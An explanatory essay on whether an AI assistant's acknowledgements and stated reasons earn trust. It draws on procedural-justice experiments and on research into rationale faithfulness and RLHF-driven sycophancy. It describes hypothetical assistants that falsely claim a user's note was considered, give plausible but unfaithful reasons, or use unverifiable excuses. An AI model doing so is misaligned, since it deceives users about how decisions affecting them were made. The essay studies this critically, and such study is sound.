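# Acknowledgement and stated reasons as trust signals in AI assistants

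## What acknowledgement and reasons signal, and when trust in them is unearned

AI assistants run on large language models, programs that produce text in reply to what a person types. People ask them for advice, and organisations use them to sort applications, answer complaints and refuse requests. A reply often contains an *acknowledgement*, words showing that the assistant has registered the user's feelings, circumstances or arguments, without necessarily agreeing with them. It may also contain a *rationale*, the reason the assistant states for an answer, decision or refusal.

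Human authorities also offer acknowledgement and reasons. A judge lets each side speak, and an official writes out the grounds for a ruling. Social psychologists study such practices under the name of *procedural justice*, which means how fair people think a decision process is, as distinct from its outcome. The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker opened the field in the 1970s, and MacCoun (2005) reviewed the next three decades of work in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*. The field's central claim is that people care about the process as well as the result, even when the result goes against them. Acknowledgement and reasons are therefore valuable to anyone who has to deliver bad news. An assistant can easily produce both, whether or not they reflect how it handled the case.

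### One refusal, written four ways

Suppose a research foundation uses an assistant to screen grant applications. One applicant wants money to restart a river survey. Equipment takes up 34 per cent of her budget, and the published rules allow 20. In a covering note she explains that a flood destroyed her sensors and that she cannot begin fieldwork without new ones. The assistant turns her down, and it could do so in any of four letters:

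- **Bare refusal:** "We will not fund this application."
- **Acknowledgement only:** "You lost your sensors in the flood, and we recognise how hard it is to rebuild a survey. We considered your note carefully. We will not fund this application."
- **Reason only:** "We will not fund this application because equipment makes up 34 per cent of the budget and the rules allow 20."
- **Both:** the acknowledgement, followed by the refusal and its reason.

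The application, the rules and the decision are the same each time, so if the applicant thinks better of the foundation after the fullest letter than after the bare refusal, the wording is the reason.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that prompting a language model to explain a prediction may influence the decision process itself, so a request for reasons can change the answer. To hold the decision fixed, the assistant in the example decides first and writes its rationale afterwards. This makes the rationale a *post-hoc explanation*. A *reasoning trace* is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. The order alone does not show whether a rationale is true. An official who writes up her grounds the next morning may remember them accurately, and text that comes before an answer may have had little influence on it.

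### What an acknowledgement conveys

An acknowledgement can signal that the assistant understood the input. The applicant can partly check this by comparing the letter with her own note. If the letter mentioned a fire and her note didn't, she would know something had gone wrong. But a program can repeat a phrase without using it for anything, and she can't check a sentence like "we understand your situation" against her note because it would fit any application.

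Acknowledgement can also convey respect for the person. MacCoun describes two explanations for why people value it. Thibaut and Walker thought that people want *voice*, the chance to express their views to whoever decides, mainly as a means to a better outcome. Someone who has given up control of the decision can still improve her odds by controlling what evidence the decider sees. Tom Tyler and Allan Lind, whose work dominated the field from the late 1980s, held that a procedure also shows people their standing in the group, partly through politeness and dignity. If they are right, courteous wording provides some of the respect it implies, because addressing someone civilly is one way of treating her with respect. But it can still give a false impression of how she is treated otherwise. If a foundation sends warm letters but discards every covering note, it has less regard for its applicants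 than the letters imply, and the applicants can't tell because they see only the letters.

"We considered your note carefully" also implies that the note counted. This is called *uptake*, meaning that what the user said really influenced the decision or answer. An applicant can easily have voice without uptake, as when a form has a comments box that no step of the screening uses. A refusal does not prove that the assistant ignored her note, since the note may have raised her score but left it below the cutoff. She cannot tell from the letter whether it counted, but someone with access to the system could find out by running the application again without the note and comparing the scores. Researchers call this a *counterfactual edit*, a change to one feature of the input to see whether the decision changes.

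Acknowledgement is easy to confuse with *sycophancy*, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the word for affirming a user's stated or implied stance when that stance is wrong, and notes that other researchers extend it to emotional validation. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has a scoring rule that gives a usable boundary. Judges labelled replies to people describing personal conflicts, and counted a reply as endorsement only if it held that the person was not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs, so a warm reply that named a fault did not count. By the same rule, acknowledging that the applicant lost her sensors is not sycophancy, but telling her that the budget was sound would be.

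The letter can also mislead her by saying "We considered your note carefully" if the screening never used the note. That statement would be false, but it doesn't endorse any of her beliefs about her budget. An assistant could therefore score perfectly on a test of sycophancy and still deceive people about whether their words made any difference.

### What a rationale conveys

The statement "Equipment makes up 34 per cent of the budget and the rules allow 20" signals that this consideration supports the decision. The applicant can check that by opening the rules and adding up her budget. She may find an error, since the limit might be 40 per cent or the rules might exempt replacement equipment. Some reasons give her nothing to check. "We will not fund this application because we had to choose among applications" is a *placebic reason*, which has the form of a reason but carries no information.

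The word "because" also implies that the consideration caused the decision, which is much harder for the applicant to check. The assistant might have marked her down for a short publication list or for the name of her university, then given the equipment limit as a respectable reason, and every figure in the letter would still be correct.

A rationale's *plausibility* is how convincing it is to its reader, and its *faithfulness* is the degree to which it reflects the factors that actually produced the decision. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) traces this distinction to a 2020 paper by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, puts it as "plausibility is not source tracking". Wang is discussing language models' explanations of human choices, but one of his arguments also applies to an assistant's explanations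 of its own decisions. A second program, given only the application and the verdict and asked for a reason, could well produce the same sentence about equipment. If it can, the quality of that sentence is no evidence of what led the assistant to its decision.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) turns the idea into a rule. A tester inserts something into the input and records whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions the insertion. A faithful explanation mentions the insertion if, and only if, the insertion changed the decision. For the applicant, the corresponding edit would lower equipment to 18 per cent of the budget and change nothing else. If the assistant now accepts her, the limit mattered. If it still refuses, the limit may still have mattered, because the publication list and the equipment limit might each have been enough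 for a refusal. Researchers have built several methods for such cases.

A stated reason can also be faithful and still be a bad reason. An assistant that wrote "we will not fund this application because of the name of your university" might be reporting the cause exactly, but the applicant would have good grounds to object to how the decision was made.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust* is an attitude. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition from organisational psychology, in which trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting. *Reliance* is behaviour, such as following advice or acting on a decision. *Trustworthiness* is a property of the assistant that does not depend on what anyone feels.

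Trust and reliance often diverge. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that a person may have to rely on a system she does not trust much, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier reviews against treating observed dependence as a substitute for trustworthiness. An applicant who does not appeal may trust the foundation, or she may have no time or no right to appeal. If she trusts the rationale and cuts the sensors from her next budget to get under the limit, she is relying on it. This helps her only if the rationale was faithful. If the real obstacle was her publication list, she has given up the sensors without improving her chances.

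It also matters what she trusts the assistant to do. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) treat all trust in AI as trust that some "contract" will hold, and insist that anyone discussing trust should state the contract. An assistant can be trustworthy for one contract and not for another. The screening system might apply the foundation's rules correctly in 99 cases out of 100 while half of its letters misstate the grounds for the decision.

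### The three-link test

*Unearned trust* is a rise in trust caused by a display, with no matching rise in accuracy, uptake or truthfulness about reasons. A test for it can start from a proposal of MacCoun's. Critics had charged that fair-looking procedures give people a "false consciousness" of unfair outcomes, and he suggested treating the charge as a set of linkages that researchers could examine one by one, without first ruling on whether the outcomes were just. Adapted to assistants, there are three:

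- **Display to belief.** Does the acknowledgement or rationale change what the user believes about the process?
- **Display to process.** Is the display more common when the process really has the feature it implies?
- **Belief to process.** Does what the user believes match what happened?

Trust is unearned when an acknowledgement or stated reason changes what readers believe about an assistant but does not reflect how the assistant produced its answer. An experiment with human readers can show that a sentence changes their beliefs, but it cannot show whether the sentence was informative about the assistant's process. Testing that requires access to the assistant and can be done without readers.

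A hypothetical example shows how the reliability of an acknowledgement depends on when it is sent. Suppose 1,000 applicants send covering notes, and the notes affect the score in 300 cases. If "we considered your note carefully" appears in the replies to 290 of those 300 applicants and 70 of the other 700, a reader who believes the sentence will be right about 81 per cent of the time. If it appears in all 1,000 replies, she will be right only 30 per cent of the time, which is the overall rate, even though her letter may be worded identically in both cases.

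The test includes the link from belief to process because a user can be right by luck. The table applies the test to four ways of running the foundation.

| How the sentence about the note appears | Display to belief | Display to process | Belief to process | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only where the note affected the score; applicants believe it | Holds | Holds | Match | Earned |
| In every letter; the screening ignores notes | Holds | Fails | Mismatch | Unearned, and mistaken |
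| In every letter by default; the screening happens to use notes | Holds | Fails | Match | Unearned, though correct |
| Only where the note affected the score; applicants take it for boilerplate | Fails | Holds | Mismatch | Missing where it would be deserved |

Jacovi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking what causes trust. They call trust warranted if it would change with the system's real trustworthiness, and unwarranted otherwise. Their example is a user who trusts a model because its interface looks good. Well-funded teams tend to build both good interfaces and good models, so the two may go together, but if someone secretly degraded the model, the interface and the user's trust would stay the same. They propose testing for this by measuring trust, making the model worse or better, and measuring trust again. The foundation could run the same test by disconnecting the covering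 notes from the scoring and seeing whether applicants become less confident that they had a hearing. Nothing in the letter could make them less confident, because the sentence is printed in every letter.

Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, set three conditions for cues that deserve to influence trust: the creator uses the cue without intent to deceive, the cue reflects a real attribute of the system, and it leads users to well-calibrated judgements. They borrow from evolutionary biology the idea that a signal stays reliable when it is too difficult for a low-quality sender to produce, and they rank an outside audit above an accuracy figure for this reason. A sentence of acknowledgement is among the easiest signals to produce, since a model can write it for a note that had no effect as easily as for one that decided the case. A rationale is only a little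 harder to produce. Liao and Sundar also describe an "explainability heuristic", by which people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without weighing its content.

The test depends on what the user took the display to mean, which is not always obvious. MacCoun recounts a case in which the lawyers had agreed on a settlement, but one feared his client would refuse it unless a judge heard her first. So the judge staged a hearing in a courtroom with no audience, where he wore his robe and let her give her account from the witness stand. Afterwards she accepted the settlement. Her trust was unearned if she believed her testimony could change the terms, since the lawyers had already fixed them, but she may have wanted only to tell a judge what had happened to her, which the hearing let her do.

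### How training can produce such displays

An assistant can come to sound attentive without anyone deciding that it should. Developers commonly train assistants on human ratings, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to score replies so that the gap between two scores predicts which reply raters prefer. The developers then train the assistant towards high-scoring replies, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

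Shapira and colleagues derive what this does to any feature of the replies. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is its reward and β is the strength of the optimisation, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The change in how often a feature g appears is

change in g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z,

where the covariance runs over the original model's replies and Z is the average of e^(βr). The feature becomes more common exactly when it goes together with higher-weighted replies. They use the result to study agreement with false beliefs, but the theorem covers any feature one can measure, including the presence of an acknowledgement.

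Suppose 30 per cent of the original model's refusals contain an acknowledgement, and raters prefer the acknowledging version 73 per cent of the time, all else being equal. In the standard scoring model, that preference corresponds to a reward gap of 1. The share of refusals with an acknowledgement then rises to 54 per cent with β at 1, and to 76 per cent with β at 2. The calculation does not include whether the covering note affected the decision.

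It is less certain why raters would have such a preference. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may favour the reply that feels more supportive or face-saving, even without sharing the user's view. Their derivation also assumes unlimited rating data and exact optimisation, which no real system has. Still, it implies that training should affect claims raters can check differently from claims they cannot. A rater who sees the letter beside the application can penalise it for mentioning a fire instead of a flood, so training should discourage that mistake. The same rater cannot see whether the note changed the score or whether the equipment limit caused the refusal, and will reward a false claim about either as readily as a true one.

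Ratings from hired judges are only one source of this pressure. Zhang and colleagues study a training set-up in which the reward is a simulated user's emotional reaction, and some of these users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. Developers can also use the reactions of real users, and OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o became the best-known case of such signals going wrong.

An "engineered" display can therefore originate in two ways. A designer may instruct the assistant to open with sympathy, or training may keep whatever wording raters or users rewarded. Wording kept by training can meet Liao and Sundar's condition about intent, since nobody meant to deceive, and still reflect nothing in the system. The applicant cannot tell which origin a display has, but the foundation would have to handle the two differently. A designer can delete an instruction, but a habit learned from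 ratings is likely to return when the assistant is next trained on the same preferences.

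## Experiments on being heard by human authorities

Thibaut and Walker separated two kinds of control that a person can have over a dispute. As Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) summarise them in *An integrative framework*, *process control* is how far people may present evidence on their own behalf before the decision, and *decision control* is whether they have any say in the decision itself. Voice is roughly process control without decision control. The grant applicant can send a covering note, but the foundation decides. MacCoun sorts the main procedures by who holds each kind of control:

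| Procedure | Process control | Decision control |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | The parties keep it | The parties keep it |
| Mediation | The parties give up some of it | The parties keep it |
| Adversarial trial | The parties keep it | The judge or jury has it |
| Inquisitorial ruling (idealised) | The inquisitor has it | The inquisitor has it |

In their early experiments, Thibaut and Walker asked American students to imagine various conflicts and to judge several ways of resolving them. The descriptions left out words such as "lawyer" and "judge" so that students would not simply favour the courts they knew. A strong majority picked the adversarial procedure as the fairest, and later researchers found the same preference in European countries whose courts are inquisitorial. People seemed willing to let someone else decide if they could first present their case.

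Thibaut and Walker thought people value being heard mainly as a means to a better outcome. If so, a hearing that cannot change the result should be worth little or nothing to the person who gets it.

### A hearing after the decision

Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). They gave 179 male students a simulated job drawing up schedules. An experimenter set every student's final goal at 10 schedules, and the researchers randomly varied whether and when a student could comment on the goal.

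The experimenter told some students the goal and gave them no chance to comment. He told others that the goal was 10 and final, but invited their views anyway. After listening, he repeated the goal in what the researchers called "a calm and reassuring tone". He gave the remaining students a tentative goal of 12, heard their opinions, and then told them he had settled on 10.

| Average | No voice | Voice after the decision | Voice before the decision |
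|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural fairness | 2.43 | 3.15 | 3.70 |
| Goal acceptance | 4.33 | 5.67 | 5.93 |
| Schedules completed | 4.67 | 5.85 | 6.58 |

Students who spoke after the decision knew that they could not change it. They still rated the procedure fairer, accepted the goal more readily and completed about 25 per cent more schedules than students who never spoke. Students who spoke before the decision scored even higher on all three measures. Compared with never speaking, speaking afterwards produced 57 per cent of the gain in perceived fairness that speaking beforehand did, 84 per cent of the gain in acceptance and 62 per cent of the gain in output.

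The researchers also asked students how much control they felt they had. MacCoun reports that both kinds of voice increased this feeling, even among students who spoke after being told that the decision was final. Voice explained 19% of the variance in fairness ratings, but only 3% after the researchers accounted for perceived control. Most of the gain in perceived fairness was therefore associated with a sense of control, which was mistaken for the students who spoke too late. Under the three-link test, the hearing changed these students' beliefs about the process without giving them any true information about it.

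The mediation result has a weakness because students rated both control and fairness after the hearing, and those who felt well treated may have given higher ratings on both. Adjusting for perceived control would then also remove part of courtesy's effect, so .03 is not a clean estimate of how much people value a hearing for its own sake.

The comparison between the two kinds of voice has a different problem. Students who spoke before the decision also appeared to win, since the goal fell from 12 to 10 after they gave their views. Their higher ratings could reflect the timing, the apparent success, or relief at a lighter load. To separate these, the researchers would have needed one group who spoke first and got no reduction, and another who got the reduction without speaking. The final goal was 10 for everybody, whatever they said, so no one had uptake, though the students who spoke first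 had more reason to think they did.

The comparison between no voice and voice after the decision is easier to interpret, because both groups had a goal of 10 from the start. But students who spoke also got a few minutes of friendly attention, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that attention from the effect of having a chance to express a view.

### What people get from speaking

Lind and Tyler explain this with their *group-value* model, in which people gain a great deal from belonging to groups but have to give some control to others who might neglect or exclude them. They therefore look for signs that an authority is neutral and trustworthy and regards them as full members. An invitation to speak is one such sign, and it can convey respect even when the decision goes against the speaker.

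The instrumental explanation implies that voice makes a procedure seem fair by leading people to expect a better result, while the group-value explanation is that voice does so by making them feel valued. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, measured both the expectation and the feeling. In their first study, 129 students had five minutes to list uses for a cardboard box, knowing that the more creative half would win $5. Some then wrote a statement arguing that their ideas were the more creative. The others heard that participants normally got this chance, but that they would be writing about their home towns instead.

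Before anyone learned the result, students who had argued their case were more confident of winning than those who had not, by about 0.65 of a standard deviation. Half would lose regardless of how many spoke, so this confidence could not be accurate for all of them. Students who had argued their case also rated the procedure fairer, at 6.88 against 6.48 on an eight-point scale. But expecting to win was almost unrelated to thinking the procedure fair, with a correlation of .035, and the researchers found no sign that speaking made the procedure seem fairer by raising students' hopes of winning.

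Their second study, with 355 participants, also measured how valued people felt and added a group who wrote about their home towns without being told that anyone could have argued a case. Fairness ratings averaged 6.58 among people given a voice, 6.28 among those who did not know of the opportunity, and 6.09 among those whom the experimenter had explicitly denied it. Feeling valued accounted for most of the difference between voice and explicit denial. When the researchers controlled for it, the standardised link between voice and fairness fell from .197 to .073. Neither feeling valued nor expecting to win reliably explained the difference between people given a voice and those who did not know of the opportunity.

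Part of the apparent benefit of being heard may therefore reflect how bad people feel when they are told they won't be heard. A refusal letter with no mention of the applicant's note is closer to silent omission than to an explicit denial, so adding an acknowledgement could have a smaller effect than the classic experiments suggest. Voice also had a modest effect compared with the outcome. Once participants knew whether they had won, winning explained about 7 per cent of the variance in how they felt about the experimenter and the session, and voice explained about 2 per cent.

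This seems to conflict with the 1990 result, in which a sense of control accounted for nearly all of the voice effect. The conflict is smaller if feeling influential is different from expecting to win. Kleine, Langenbach and Zhurakhovska separated the two in an experiment reported in *How Voice Shapes Reactions to Impartial Decision-Makers*. Participants in Cologne worked in groups of three. One did a long, well-paid counting task, another did a short, badly paid version of it, and the third received a flat fee of five euros to divide the other two's joint earnings "in a fair way". In two of the three treatments, the person with the long task first told the divider what split would be fair, either as a number alone or with up to 800 characters of argument.

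People who had sent a number rated their influence on the split at 5.55 on a scale from 0 to 10, and people who had added an argument rated theirs at 4.97, compared with 1.90 for those who had sent nothing. But those who had sent something did not expect more money. They expected about 1,230 of the 2,000 units at stake, compared with 1,334 for those who had sent nothing, though the difference was not statistically reliable. On average, the dividers gave less to people who had sent something.

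As well as collecting ratings, Kleine and colleagues gave the person with the long task a further 1,000 units and asked how much they would pass to the divider for each of the 21 possible splits of the earnings. People gave an average of 103 units when they had no voice, 210 after stating only a number, and 181 after stating a number with an argument. Having a voice raised gifts by about 90 per cent overall, with no detectable difference between the two forms. It raised them even when the split left people with less than half, though the effect faded for the most lopsided splits. Since the gifts cost real money, politeness towards a researcher is an unlikely explanation.

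Women accounted for nearly all of the increase, and men gave about 100 units whatever the treatment. This result comes from an exploratory analysis and is hard to generalize, because Lind, Kanfer and Earley found their effects in men.

Other researchers have tried to separate the chance to speak from speaking. *Action or opportunity* (Avery, 2000), a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates, found that having the opportunity to speak predicted how fair people thought the procedure was, but using it did not. *Disentangling the effects of voice* (Avery and Quiñones, 2002) distinguished four things that earlier studies had often merged: whether people had an opportunity to speak, whether they thought they had one, how much they said, and whether it had any influence. In this study, 102 students took part in a simulated exercise in planning an orientation week. Perceived opportunity predicted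 how fair they thought the procedure was, even after accounting for real opportunity, and the effect of speaking depended on whether it had influence. The lowest fairness ratings came from students who had no official opportunity, saw little chance to speak, and spoke up a great deal anyway without influence.

These results suggest that an authority can easily raise its fairness ratings by inviting people to speak, because many will be content to know that they could have spoken. Those who put effort into responding are the most likely to notice that the invitation is empty.

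### Being asked and then ignored

Management researchers use the term *pseudo voice* for asking people's views with no intention of considering them. It should work as well as genuine consultation as long as people don't detect it. Corgnet and Hernán-González (2011), in *Don't Ask Me If You Will Not Listen*, studied what happens when people can see that someone asked for their preference and then overrode it.

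One experiment paired an "agent", who had 12 points, with a "principal", who had 2. The agent could transfer points, and the principal received two for each point transferred. Before the transfer, both players chose from five rules that set how much each size of transfer would cost the agent. The principal could pay a fee to see the agent's choice, then adopt it or impose a different rule. A principal who didn't pay imposed a rule without seeing the agent's choice.

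Agents transferred the most when their principals consulted them and followed their advice, which only 22.5 per cent of principals did. Agents whose principals did not consult them transferred 28 per cent less. Agents whose principals consulted them and then ignored the advice transferred 46 per cent less than those whose advice was followed, and a quarter less than those who were never consulted. 24.5 per cent of principals consulted and ignored their agents, at their own expense. Most of them said that their own rule was better, and only 4 per cent of principals said that they wanted to keep control.

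The principals chose how to behave, so the comparison is not fully experimental, and those who overrode their agents may have differed in other ways. Agents who got their way also faced the costs they preferred, which would make them more generous regardless of how they felt about being consulted. The gap between ignored agents and agents who were never asked is more informative, because both groups had to accept the principal's choice. Even in that comparison, some agents who were never asked must have got their preferred rule by coincidence.

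In the 1970s, Folger described a *frustration effect*, in which people who had a say react worse to a bad outcome than people who had none, because being heard raised their hopes. The contest run by Hildreth and colleagues could have produced this effect, since voice made participants more optimistic and half of them lost. But voice improved people's reactions overall, and its effect did not differ reliably between winners and losers.

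The difference may lie in what the decider stands to gain. The principals who overrode their agents were playing for money, whereas the divider in Cologne earned five euros whatever happened. Kleine and colleagues draw this contrast themselves and cite supporting evidence from a bargaining experiment by Qiyan Ong and colleagues (2012). Responders in that experiment accepted lower offers after expressing an opinion to the experimenter, but held out for more after expressing one to the person making the offer. According to Fox's *Psycholegal Scholarship's Contribution to False Consciousness About Injustice* (1999), the social psychologist Ronald Cohen observed in 1985 that employees often see through sham participation in a company, where managers have obvious interests. Cohen found that people generally don't react this way in courts, because they regard judges as neutral.

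*When Does Voice Have to be More Than Only Listening?* reports two laboratory experiments that compared letting people voice their views before a decision with letting them do so afterward, under leaders who seemed more or less confident. Voice after the decision produced more negative emotion and more willingness to withdraw, but only when the leader seemed highly confident.

An authority that lets people speak but ignores what they say thus runs the least risk when it looks disinterested and leaves no trace of having ignored them. A foundation's screening assistant could easily meet both conditions, because it has no visible stake in the grant and the applicant never sees whether her note changed the score.

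### Hearings in courts and workplaces

Many litigants will forgo a private settlement to get a hearing. In the 1980s New Jersey began sending car-accident claims worth up to $15,000 to arbitration before trial. The hearings were quick and informal, and either side could reject the result. Officials expected the program to relieve the courts, but MacCoun reports that private settlements fell from 92 to 45 per cent of cases because people who would once have settled now wanted a hearing. When researchers asked litigants why, the most common answer was to "tell my side of the story", which both plaintiffs and defendants rated above winning.

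Lind, Carol Kulik and colleagues (1993) later studied what happened after such hearings, using pooled cases from arbitration programmes in US federal courts in nine states. Whether litigants accepted the arbitrator's award depended more on how fair they thought the procedure had been (a standardised path coefficient of .47) than on the size of the award (.20). A standardised path coefficient estimates how strongly one variable is related to another when the other variables in the model stay fixed, on a common scale so that coefficients can be compared.

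These figures are observational, so they cannot show that a fairer hearing would have made the same litigant accept the same award. Litigants already inclined to accept may have remembered the hearing more favourably, or a conciliatory temperament could have produced both the favourable opinion and the acceptance. Fairness is also the litigant's own judgement, while the award is an objective sum, and MacCoun warns against comparing predictors in this way because measurement error and a narrow range of values can shrink either coefficient. The data also cannot isolate the effect of voice, because good hearings tend to combine a chance to speak with courtesy and explanations, and explanations have their own effects.

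Political psychologists have disagreed about whether fair procedures make an institution seem legitimate or legitimacy makes its procedures seem fair, and the correlations fit both accounts. James Gibson (1989) found a correlation of .42 between thinking that an institution's procedures were fair and regarding the institution as legitimate, and one of .15 between legitimacy and accepting its policies. The direct link between fairness and acceptance was only .05. Gibson took this as evidence that legitimacy affects how people view procedures. Tyler and Kenneth Rasinski replied that if fairness led to legitimacy, and legitimacy to acceptance, the link between fairness and acceptance should be .42 × .15 = .06, close to Gibson's .05. MacCoun concludes that the influence almost surely runs both ways.

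Jeffery Mondak then ran an experiment in which he told some respondents that the US Supreme Court was scrupulous in its procedures, and found that this did not increase the Court's legitimacy. MacCoun finds the study unpersuasive because Mondak could change only what people heard about the Court, not how it behaved. That limitation makes the study more relevant to an assistant's assurances, because "We considered your note carefully" is also only a statement about procedure. Mondak's null result is a reason to doubt that such statements always work, at least for an institution that people already know.

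The results also depend on which kind of acceptance researchers measure. Tyler and Yuen Huo surveyed Californians about their encounters with police and courts. Trust in the authority's motives (.46) and fair treatment (.32) predicted willingness to accept the outcome far better than the fairness of the outcome did (.09). For a direct measure of compliance, the three figures were .12, .06 and .07. Tyler and Huo explained the drop by noting that fear of punishment can also make people comply. A procedure that makes people say they are much more willing to accept a decision may have much less effect on whether they comply with it.

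### Where being heard matters less

Lind and Kees van den Bos later developed *fairness heuristic theory*, which treats the voice effect as a response to uncertainty. People who hand control to an authority want to know whether it will exploit them. They rarely have direct evidence, so they rely on the fairness of the procedure when they don't know enough about the authority or the outcome.

If so, voice should matter less to people who already know whether they can trust the authority. Van den Bos, Henk Wilke and Lind found in 1998 that voice had a weaker effect when participants knew that the authority was trustworthy, and also when they knew that it was not. In related experiments, voice had less influence when people learned the outcome before the procedure, or when they could see what others had received. The effect usually shrank but did not disappear. MacCoun doubts that these conditions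 are common outside the laboratory, where people seldom learn the outcome first or see everybody else's. An applicant who receives a single refusal letter knows little about the screening and nothing about the other applicants, and so has little besides the letter's courtesies by which to judge the process.

Strong moral convictions can override the effect of fair procedure. Linda Skitka and David Houston asked people to evaluate a criminal verdict. When the defendant's guilt was uncertain, due process affected how fair the verdict seemed. But when participants had independent evidence that he was innocent, they judged a conviction unfair even if the police and court had behaved properly. In another study, Skitka found that deeply held beliefs predicted acceptance of court and legislative decisions better than procedural fairness did. It is unclear when convictions override procedure. MacCoun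 points out that litigants presumably feel strongly about their own cases, yet even those who lose respond to a fair hearing.

The group-value model also predicts that respect from an authority means little to people who do not care about the group that authority represents. Huo and colleagues (1996) surveyed union members of several ethnic backgrounds about conflicts with their supervisors. Workers who thought the procedure was fair were generally more willing to accept the supervisor's decision, except those who identified strongly with an ethnic minority and weakly with American society. This combination later turned out to be rare. Voice also matters more to people who dislike powerful people being aloof, an attitude more common in the United States and Germany than in China or Mexico.

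### The charge of false consciousness

If people accept bad outcomes more readily after a hearing, anyone who imposes bad outcomes has a reason to hold one just for show. Cohen raised this concern in 1985 about schemes that consult employees. He argued that because employers and workers have conflicting interests, limited participation can be a "strategic device to induce loyalty and commitment". He later coined the phrase "fabrications of justice" for false beliefs about fairness that those who benefit from an injustice deliberately instill in those who suffer from it.

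The sociologist Erving Goffman described the technique in a 1952 essay, "On Cooling the Mark Out". After con artists take a victim's money, they need the victim, or "mark", to go home quietly, so they give him "instruction in the philosophy of taking a loss". Goffman saw the same thing in the complaints departments of shops and in the honorary titles that console people who have lost real positions. The judge who put on his robe to hear a litigant whose lawyers had already settled her case was doing something similar. MacCoun also describes an insurance executive who asked him how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal, in the hope that fewer customers would contest their claims.

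Lind and colleagues interviewed 996 people who had lost their jobs. How the employer had treated them during the dismissal was a better predictor of whether they sued than the expected value of the suit. The researchers estimated that employers could have saved $13,200 per dismissal by ensuring that workers saw their treatment as honest and respectful. The saving depends on what workers perceive, and employers could create that perception without being honest.

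Fox extends the charge to the researchers. He argues that procedures that look fair often are not, and that even when they are technically fair, the outcome may already be decided. He also objects to turning the finding that people care about procedure into advice that they should care about it more than about results. Tyler has maintained that his work is neutral on whether people ought to defer to authorities. Fox thinks officials nevertheless learn from it to direct attention away from the result and toward the method.

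A staged hearing can also harm people who are satisfied with it, though less obviously. *High procedural fairness* reports that fair procedures are far less likely to improve people's opinion of themselves when outcomes are bad, and may even lower it. People who believe the process was sound have fewer things to blame besides themselves. The applicant who trusts her letter may conclude that her survey was not worth funding, even though the note explaining it was never read during the screening.

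Critics call the concept of "false consciousness" patronising because it lets scholars dismiss anyone who disagrees with them as deluded. Fox takes the objection seriously but cites the social psychologist John Jost, who notes that psychologists routinely help people correct false and harmful beliefs in other parts of life. The objection is also weaker against checkable claims, such as whether a note affected a score.

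The more substantial reply is that a respectful hearing is worth having whatever it leads to. Tyler, Huo and Lind (1999) found that people choosing a procedure in advance wanted the one most likely to get them the best result, but afterwards judged it by how they had been treated. A sceptic will say that people who can no longer change the result are rationalising when they decide it mattered less. Tyler and colleagues think the later judgement is better informed, because people assume beforehand that they care only about winning and learn from experience that they care about being treated well. MacCoun leaves the question open, because people can distort their judgements both before and after a decision.

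The New Jersey litigants' choice supports Tyler's side. They could have settled but chose a hearing before they knew the result, so they were not merely reconciling themselves to a loss. But the arbitrators could still rule for them, so their choice does not show that they would have wanted a hearing whose result was already fixed. Nobody asked the woman who testified in the empty courtroom whether she would have valued her hearing as much if she had known that the terms were already decided.

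Telling people that their comments cannot change a decision does not necessarily stop them from feeling that they have some control over it. In Lind, Kanfer and Earley's experiment, the experimenter told students that the decision was final before asking for their comments, and those who commented still felt that they had more control than those who did not. The researchers saw a danger in this, reasoning that if voice improves fairness ratings after such a plain denial of influence, it should improve them even more when a decider hides that lack of influence. They suspected that such concealment was more common outside the laboratory.

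## Experiments on being given reasons

Real hearings usually combine a chance to speak with an explanation, but some researchers have studied explanations on their own. Shaw, Wild and Colquitt (2003), in *To justify or excuse?*, combined results from 54 independent samples. They looked at how fair people thought a decision was and whether people responded by cooperating (for instance, working harder), retaliating (anything from complaints to theft) or withdrawing (quitting or taking their business elsewhere). Explanations strongly affected both the fairness judgements and the responses.

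Some kinds of explanation worked better than others. Bobocel and Zdaniuk (2005), in *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?*, define an *excuse* as an explanation that admits the outcome is bad but denies responsibility for it. The foundation could excuse its refusal by telling the applicant that a fall in income had left it with nothing to give. A *justification* accepts responsibility but denies that the outcome is as bad as it seems. The foundation could justify its refusal by saying that the limit on equipment leaves more money for field staff.

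Shaw and his colleagues found that excuses helped more than justifications, as they had predicted from a theory by Robert Folger and Russell Cropanzano. In an earlier version of that theory, people resent a bad outcome when they can imagine getting a better one if the authority had acted differently. An excuse makes the better outcome harder to imagine because it implies that the authority had no choice, whereas an authority who offers a justification admits having had a choice and defends it.

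The ranking does not hold everywhere. Conlon and Murray (1996) studied companies' replies to complaints and found that customers reacted better when the company accepted responsibility than when it made excuses. They reasoned that people who write to complain have already decided whom to blame. *Explanations*, a study of how firms recover from poor service, found that excuses and apologies satisfied customers more than justifications did, but only when customers thought the explanation was good.

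If excuses do tend to work best, the most effective explanation is often one the recipient cannot check. An assistant can say "We had no choice" in almost any case by attributing the decision to a rule or budget that somebody else set.

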